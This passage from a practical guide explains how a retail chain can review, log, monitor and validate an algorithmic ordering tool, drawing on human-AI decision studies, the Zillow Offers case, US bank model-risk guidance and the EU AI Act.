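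Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than people, and it often follows a visible mistake. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), cite research showing that people tolerate errors less from algorithms than from other people. But even a tool that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of making at least one error in 20 orders. A manager who gives up on the tool after its first bad order will probably do so within days, having learned almost nothing about its accuracy.

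Green and Chen's experiments suggest that people can't tell how good a tool is from using it. Online participants used a risk score to help them predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would repay. The score usually made their predictions more accurate, but participants couldn't judge its accuracy or their own, and they didn't rely on it more when it performed better. Judges and loan officers may do better than these participants, but a company would be unwise to assume so without measuring it.

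In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people change their minds when an opaque tool gives advice without a probability. For each of 160 photographs, 377 Americans stated the probability that the person shown was over 21. An AI assistant then labelled the person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. If an estimate above 50% counts as "over 21", participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2% after the advice, compared with 76.3% for the AI alone.

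Half of the participants knew the AI's record. It answered "over" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who weren't. If participants had trusted their own estimates and treated the AI's errors as independent of theirs, an "over" would have moved someone who saw a 45% chance that the person was over 21 to about 69%, and someone who saw a 2.5% chance to only about 7%. Instead, participants between 40% and 50% moved up by about eight points, while those at 10% or below rose from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%. The larger move may have been sensible, since people who feel certain are often wrong. The small moves near 50% are harder to defend, because people there had the least reason to prefer their own view.

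Knowing the AI's record made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, so displaying a tool's hit rate may do little to improve its users' decisions. The experiment provides less evidence about aversion to AI advice. Participants changed their estimates slightly less after seeing advice that looked wrong to them, but this effect almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors, and participants never learned the true ages during the experiment.

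### Designing the review

Asking reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the tool's is a popular safeguard against automation bias. It helped people correct a model's apartment prices in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, but it can also entrench the first answer. In 284 cases in the knee-scan study, the radiologist's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, and the radiologist kept the wrong diagnosis in 238 of them (84%). In the same situation, the endoscopists kept theirs only 23% of the time. All seven clinical studies used this order, so they can't show whether it works better than seeing the advice first. The surest benefit of answering first is a record of what the person would have done without the tool.

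Once the tool's and the manager's answers are both recorded, the company can also combine them by formula. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that gains are well documented when software combines independent judgements statistically, but not when people interact with the AI's output. Suppose the tool forecasts demand of 130 punnets and the manager forecasts 100. If demand turns out to be 112, the tool misses by 18 and the manager by 12, but the average of their forecasts, 115, misses by only three. If demand is 140, the average misses by 25 and the tool by only ten. Averaging therefore helps most when the two tend to err in different directions, which the company can check from past forecasts.

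Overrides are easier to check when people must give a reason. Somebody can confirm a specific reason such as "school fair on Saturday", but not "looks too high". However, people can easily invent a convincing reason, as the allocators at Tapestry did, and none of the field experiments above tested this requirement on its own. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they followed basic principles such as limiting adjustments. Requiring a reason may help limit adjustments because the extra effort discourages people from making them on a whim.

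The evidence is better for sending reviewers only selected cases. Suppose the tool in the first example can flag 200 of its 1,000 cases as doubtful, and 60 of its 100 errors are among them. The same reviewer repairs 24 of those errors and spoils seven of the 140 right answers, a net gain of 17 right answers. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would produce a net loss of five, because in the other 800 the reviewer would repair 16 errors and spoil 38 right answers. The chain still needs to check a small random sample of the unflagged cases, or it won't notice if the flag starts missing serious errors.

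The flag could be a low stated probability, if the tool is well calibrated, or a simple rule such as "new product" or "price never used before". The parts merchants' success with growing products supports the "new product" rule. The choice can also depend on what people do worse than a model. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes an experiment in which salespeople at an aluminium retailer were each shown prices from a model of their own past pricing. Profit on quotes where they saw the model's price rose by 11%, although the model had less information than the salesperson. In most cases, the model's prices were more profitable because it applied the salesperson's approach more consistently.

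Head office can measure the repair rate by planting known errors. It could add 50 wrong orders to the managers' screens over a few months and use software to remove them before they reach a supplier. If managers catch 20, the estimated repair rate is 40%, with a plausible range of about 28% to 54%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because anyone can spot an obvious mistake such as an order for 9,000 yoghurts. This test doesn't measure how often managers spoil good orders, so the chain has to estimate that from ordinary orders and their results. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, but that would need a separate test.

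Any of these designs can fail if there are too many cases. A shop with 300 perishable products would need five hours a day to give each order one minute. At Zara, heavier workloads were associated with more overrides in company-owned shops and, if anything, fewer in franchises, so a company can't assume that overworked reviewers will approve everything. A shop manager with 20 minutes before the deadline might check the 20 orders where a mistake would cost the most.

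For a single decision, such as the commercial director's choice between two brands, nobody can measure a repair rate. The director can still write down a choice and the reasons for it before asking the language model, and change that choice only for a fact or argument that holds up when checked outside the chat.

### Keeping an override log

The chain can find out whether its overrides help by keeping a log. Each line records the date, shop and product, the version of the tool, its recommendation, the person who reviewed it, the final order, the reason for any change, and the result. The log should include recommendations that managers accepted, because otherwise nobody can count the errors they missed. The reviewer has to enter the reason before the result is known.

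The example below again uses £8 for a missing unit and £2 for a wasted one.

| Product | Tool's order | Manager's order | Reason | Units sold | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | 100 | 130 | School fair | 120 | +£140 |
| Yoghurt | 110 | 140 | Ran out yesterday | 105 | −£60 |
| Salad | 60 | 40 | Rain expected | 35 | +£40 |
| Fish | 30 | 20 | Looks too high | 20 (sold out) | Between −£80 and +£20 |

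The tool's strawberry order would have left 20 customers without a punnet, costing £160, while the manager's order wasted ten punnets, costing £20. The fish sold out, so nobody knows whether the ten extra portions would have sold.

This gap makes cuts look better than they are. When a manager raises an order, the chain can always work out the difference in cost, even if the shelf empties, because every extra unit sold is one that the tool's order would have missed. When a manager cuts an order, the chain can work out the saving if stock is left over, but not the difference if the shelf empties. An analyst who leaves out the cases without a figure will count the successful cuts and drop most of the failures. To find out what cuts cost, the chain could place the tool's original order in a random tenth of these cases and compare the results, much as Zalando did with prices.

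Overrides also affect the tool's later recommendations, because they change the sales figures it learns from. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a paper co-written by one of its experts, describes the same effect with prices. In that analysis, early overrides help the algorithm learn, while later ones are useful mainly for correcting its errors. People and the algorithm together can do better than either alone, but not if the people's judgement is too biased. The supplier therefore needs the log as well, so it can tell which sales followed the tool's own orders.

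A few log entries are weak evidence about any one manager, since someone whose overrides helped 12 times out of 20 may just have been lucky. Head office can learn sooner which kinds of override help by grouping them by reason across all 40 shops. If, over several months, changes for local events make money and changes made because a product ran out the day before lose money, head office can tell managers to stop making the second kind and ask the supplier to add a calendar of local events to the tool.

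## Monitoring, independent validation and legal duties

Drift is a change in the world, the data or the model that makes past evidence about a tool out of date. Suppose the food chain's planning tool passes a backtest and a trial in the spring. By November, the shops may have different customers, the records may come from a new system and the supplier may have replaced the model, while the shop managers' screens look the same.

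### Which changes show up early

| What changes | Example | Where it first shows |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | Head office runs twice as many promotions | The inputs, before any sales |
| Customers' behaviour | A discount rival opens near shop 12 | The results |
| A data feed | The weather service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit | The inputs, the same morning |
| Customers' response to the tool | Regulars learn to wait for the 6 p.m. markdown | The results |
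| Staff's use of the tool | Managers stop checking orders | The override log |
| The model | The supplier installs a new version overnight | The answers to saved requests |

A change in the mix of cases can raise the overall error rate even if the model's error rate on each type of case stays the same. Suppose the tool gets 5% of orders wrong on ordinary days and 30% on promotion days. When one day in five has a promotion, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If head office doubles the number of promotion days, the rate becomes 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. The chain could calculate this increase from the promotions calendar, but only if it has separate test results for promotion days.

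A new rival is harder to detect because the weather, prices and calendar look the same as last year, even though customers buy less. Until enough results arrive, the best source may be the manager of shop 12, who has watched the rival's shop being built for weeks. Head office could ask every manager once a month what has changed nearby.

Faults in a data feed are the easiest to catch. Each morning, software can compare the inputs, and the share that are blank, with their usual levels. If the temperature for a mild day arrives as 60 degrees instead of 16, somebody should find out why before the orders go out.

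To detect a new model version, the chain can save 50 past requests and rerun them every week. The answers should stay the same unless the supplier has refitted or replaced the model. With a language model, only a change larger than its usual variation counts. Changed answers mean that the old test results may no longer apply, but they don't show whether the new version is better or worse.

### A simple alarm

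Suppose head office checks a random 100 orders each month, and long experience shows that about 10% are wrong by an agreed definition. With n orders and a normal error rate p, a common alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average:

limit = n × p + 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here that is 10 + 3 × 3 = 19 errors. If nothing has changed, the monthly count will exceed 19 only about once in 500 months, so an alarm is worth investigating.

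The absence of an alarm is much less informative. If the true error rate rises to 15%, only about 11% of months will have more than 19 errors and trigger an alarm. There is an even chance that six months will pass without one, even though the tool is making 50% more errors.

Adding months together helps, because chance variation matters less in a larger total.

| Months pooled | Expected errors at 10% | Alarm above | Chance of an alarm at 15% |
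|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 11% |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 46% |
| 6 | 60 | 82 | 80% |

These chances apply once all the pooled months come after the change. In the first month after it, a three-month total still contains two good months, which partly hide the bad one.

A cumulative chart avoids having to choose a fixed number of months. Each month, the analyst takes the running total, adds the month's errors and subtracts 12. If the total is below zero, it goes back to zero:

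new total = max(0, old total + errors − 12)

The 12 subtracted each month lies between the ten errors expected normally and the 15 that head office wants to detect. The total therefore tends to stay near zero while the tool works as usual and to climb by about three a month if the error rate reaches 15%. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 12.

| Month | Errors | Running total |
|---|---|---|
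| 1 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 |

None of these months comes close to 19 errors, but the chart raises an alarm in the fourth. At a true error rate of 15%, the chart takes between four and five months on average to raise an alarm, while the monthly limit takes more than nine. False alarms are about equally rare with both. The monthly limit is still worth keeping for sudden failures because it has a 90% chance of raising an alarm in the first month if the error rate jumps to 25%.

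Checking more orders also helps. With 400 checked a month, the monthly limit is 58 errors, and the chance of detecting a rise in the error rate to 15% in the first month increases from 11% to about 58%.

As in a backtest, these figures assume that errors are independent, so the sample should cover many different days. They also assume that the normal rate is 10%. If that figure came from a single month with ten errors in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, which is too wide a range for setting a limit.

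After an alarm, comparing the tool with the baseline over the same months can help identify the cause. If the simple rule of ordering last week's demand also got worse, demand has probably become harder to predict. If only the tool got worse, the data feeds and the supplier's latest update are the first places to look.

### When to pause the tool

It would be a mistake to switch the tool off at every alarm. If managers ordering by themselves get 20% of orders wrong, replacing a tool that now gets 15% wrong makes things worse. The chain needs rules that compare the tool with whatever would take its place, and it should write them before anything goes wrong:

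1. If a data feed fails, managers stop using the affected orders that day and use the simple rule.
2. If the cumulative chart reaches its limit, the analyst has a week to look for the cause, and managers check the most expensive orders by hand in the meantime.
3. If the tool's orders have cost more than the simple rule's would have over the past three months, head office pauses the tool.
4. If the supplier changes the model, the new version runs silently for two weeks before any shop uses its orders.
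5. After a pause, the tool returns only when it has done well on orders from after the repair.

One named person needs the authority to apply these rules without waiting for a meeting. The shops also need to manage without the tool if necessary, which may be difficult if nobody has ordered by hand for two years.

Three months may be too long to wait for results when decisions commit a lot of money. In that case, the chain also needs a limit on how much it can commit before the results arrive.

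### Zillow Offers

The American property company Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes from their owners and resold them. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a business school case by Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022), describes how the business used Zillow's home value algorithm to buy quickly. To make a profit, Zillow had to predict what each home would later sell for. Even if it valued a home accurately on the day of purchase, it could lose money if prices then fell.

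Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. It therefore learned the selling price of fewer than one home for every three it bought. In November, it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

In its results for that quarter, Zillow (2021) reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It had already stopped making new offers, so it had presumably agreed to buy these homes before the pause. Pausing a tool doesn't cancel the commitments a company has already made on its advice.

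The $304 million was itself based on a forecast, because Zillow calculated it by comparing what it had paid for homes with its latest estimates of future prices. Zillow later reported that fourth-quarter losses on its stock of homes were lower than expected, so those estimates may have been too pessimistic.

Accounts of the cause differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Zillow blamed a labour shortage when it paused new offers in October, but that it soon became clear the company had misread a fast-moving market and overpaid. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". In its results, Zillow also mentioned limits on how many homes it could resell, which pushed some sales into the next quarter.

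These explanations are compatible, because when sales take longer, a price forecast has to extend further ahead, where it is less reliable. But the algorithm's errors can't be separated from the managers' decision to keep buying at that pace using these statements alone, so the case is weak evidence that the algorithm was bad. It is better evidence for limiting purchases, since a rule that tied new purchases to recent sales would have reduced the loss whichever explanation is right.

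### Guidance for American banks

Banks have used models to approve loans and measure risk for decades, and their supervisors have written some of the most detailed advice on checking these models. On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their main guidance, a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

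The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation and monitoring into three parts. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by asking whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. For the food chain, they might ask whether the tool treats a day when yoghurt sold out as a day of low demand. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened, for example in a backtest. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change.

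The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get changes made. Companies can easily overlook influence. If an analyst shows that the tool orders too much fish but can't persuade anyone to change it, the chain will keep throwing fish away.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the seller withholds the code, data or method. The agencies advise banks to learn roughly how the model works, what data its makers used and how well it has performed. They also advise banks to keep comparing its output with outcomes. Either the bank's own staff or outsiders can validate the model. If the seller has adapted it for the bank, the bank should document and evaluate those changes.

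The effort should also match the model's importance, which the agencies judge by its purpose and by how much the bank's decisions depend on it. For an unimportant model, it may be enough to keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for signs that it has become important. The agencies also warn that even a sound, accurate model can be risky if people misuse it, for example by planning staffing from stock-out probabilities.

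SR 26-2 has little legal force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which acts by itself. A food chain has no duty to follow it, but can use it as a free checklist for its ordering tool.

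The new guidance is also less specific than the old. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance drops detailed discussions of early-warning measures and override analysis. It also puts less weight on the validator's independence, because the agencies now consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewer's position in the organisation.

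That is reasonable for a large bank whose experts can recognise a rigorous review. A manager without such expertise can't easily judge how rigorous a review is, but can find out who paid for it and whether the reviewer's income depends on its conclusion. The reviewer's independence is therefore more useful to a food chain than the new guidance suggests.

In November, the OCC partly filled the gap left by excluding language models and agents. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes a document that helps bank examiners assess such systems but adds no new requirements. The document covers keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, and having a way to suspend the system or reverse harmful actions.

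Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), another law firm's summary, highlights two ideas that would suit other companies. The first is to base controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts text. The second is to describe the permitted use in testable terms. For the commercial director's assistant, "supports brand strategy" is too vague, but the chain can check a log against "may read the accounts and compare brands, but may not contact suppliers or change prices".

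### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has legal force, but its main duties cover only "high-risk" systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among the uses that can make a system high-risk. Ordering yoghurt is not one of these uses. If the chain opened shops in Ireland and used a tool to rank job applicants there, that tool would probably be high-risk.

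The human oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14* mainly concern the company that makes the system. That company must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Reviewers who are aware of this bias can still miss errors, so a company that meets the legal standard has reason to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

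The company that uses the system is the "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its duties. In the recruitment example, the chain would have to:

- follow the maker's instructions and put competent, trained people with real authority in charge of oversight;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the maker and the authorities if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights;
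- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell applicants that it uses the system, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on staff.

An applicant whom the chain rejected might also have a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The chain might explain that the tool scored the application 42 out of 100, that recruiters normally reject scores below 50, and that a recruiter read the application before confirming the rejection. The article doesn't require a full account of how the model works.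 A SHAP chart alone would probably not be enough, because it leaves out what the recruiter did.

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of these duties through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The dates now stand as follows:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
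| Article 86, the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Article 86 formally applies already, because the July law doesn't postpone it. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define high-risk recruitment systems don't apply until December 2027, so people probably can't use the right before then. Data protection law may already give them a similar right, so a company that receives such a request should ask a lawyer before refusing it.

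Older systems get a further exemption. The high-risk duties will cover a recruitment tool that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its maker substantially changes it after that date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A major update from the supplier could therefore give the chain new legal duties and make its old test results out of date.

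Companies already have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of every AI system they use, including an ordering tool in an Irish shop. The July law softened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### What to obtain from the supplier

These five requests, best made before the chain signs the contract, cover most of what it will need later:

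| Request | A useful answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Next-day orders of chilled food in shops open for at least a year" | "Retail optimisation" |
| Test results by segment | Waste and missed sales by region, product type and promotion, with the number of cases | One overall accuracy figure |
| Notice of updates | A month's warning, a list of changes and a period when the old version stays available | "We improve the model continuously" |
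| Logged outputs | Every recommendation with its date, inputs and model version, in a file the chain can keep | A screen showing the last 30 days |
| Independent validation | The full report, and the name of whoever chose and paid the validator | A quotation from a satisfied customer |

Results by segment show where to expect more errors, and managers can use them to calculate how a change in the mix of cases will affect the error rate. The statement of intended use shows when the chain is using the tool in a setting the evidence doesn't cover, such as a new shop.

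A right to the logs only helps if someone can retrieve them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have policies on keeping records, but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The chain can test this by asking a colleague to produce every order the tool recommended for shop 12 last March. If that takes three weeks, the logs will be of little use in an emergency.

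The validator could be an analyst from the chain's finance department, a consultant or a university statistician. The chain should choose and pay this person itself, and the fee must not depend on the result. The validator needs the full list of recommendations, not just the supplier's summary. An earlier review commissioned by the supplier may still be right, but the chain should ask whether the supplier has other reviews it didn't publish. The validator's report should go to the person who can pause the tool.

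A full review may cost more than it saves if the tool orders only a few hundred pounds' worth of herbs a week. The chain could then rely on the logs, the cumulative chart and the supplier's own test results, and commission a review if it extends the tool to all fresh food.

### Where specialist help is unavoidable

A manager can count errors, keep a cumulative chart and ask for these documents without help. Some other questions need a specialist, because a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one:

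- A statistician should design any trial in which shops affect each other, and any analysis of records that leave out refused applicants or lost sales.
- Testing whether a recruitment or lending tool discriminates needs both a statistician and a lawyer. The chain may not hold data on applicants' ethnicity, and the law restricts how it can collect and use such data.
- A lawyer has to decide whether a borderline tool is high-risk. A tool that plans shifts from expected sales is probably not, but one that assigns shifts according to each worker's past behaviour may be.
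- A security specialist should review any AI system that can spend money, send messages or change records without a person's approval.
- If an error could injure someone, experts in that field have to judge the tool, since a month with only a few errors could still include a fatal one.

The manager still has to tell the specialist what the tool is for, what each kind of mistake costs and what the company would do without it. A statistician can calculate how many wrong orders an alarm limit will miss, and the manager then has to decide whether the chain can tolerate that number.
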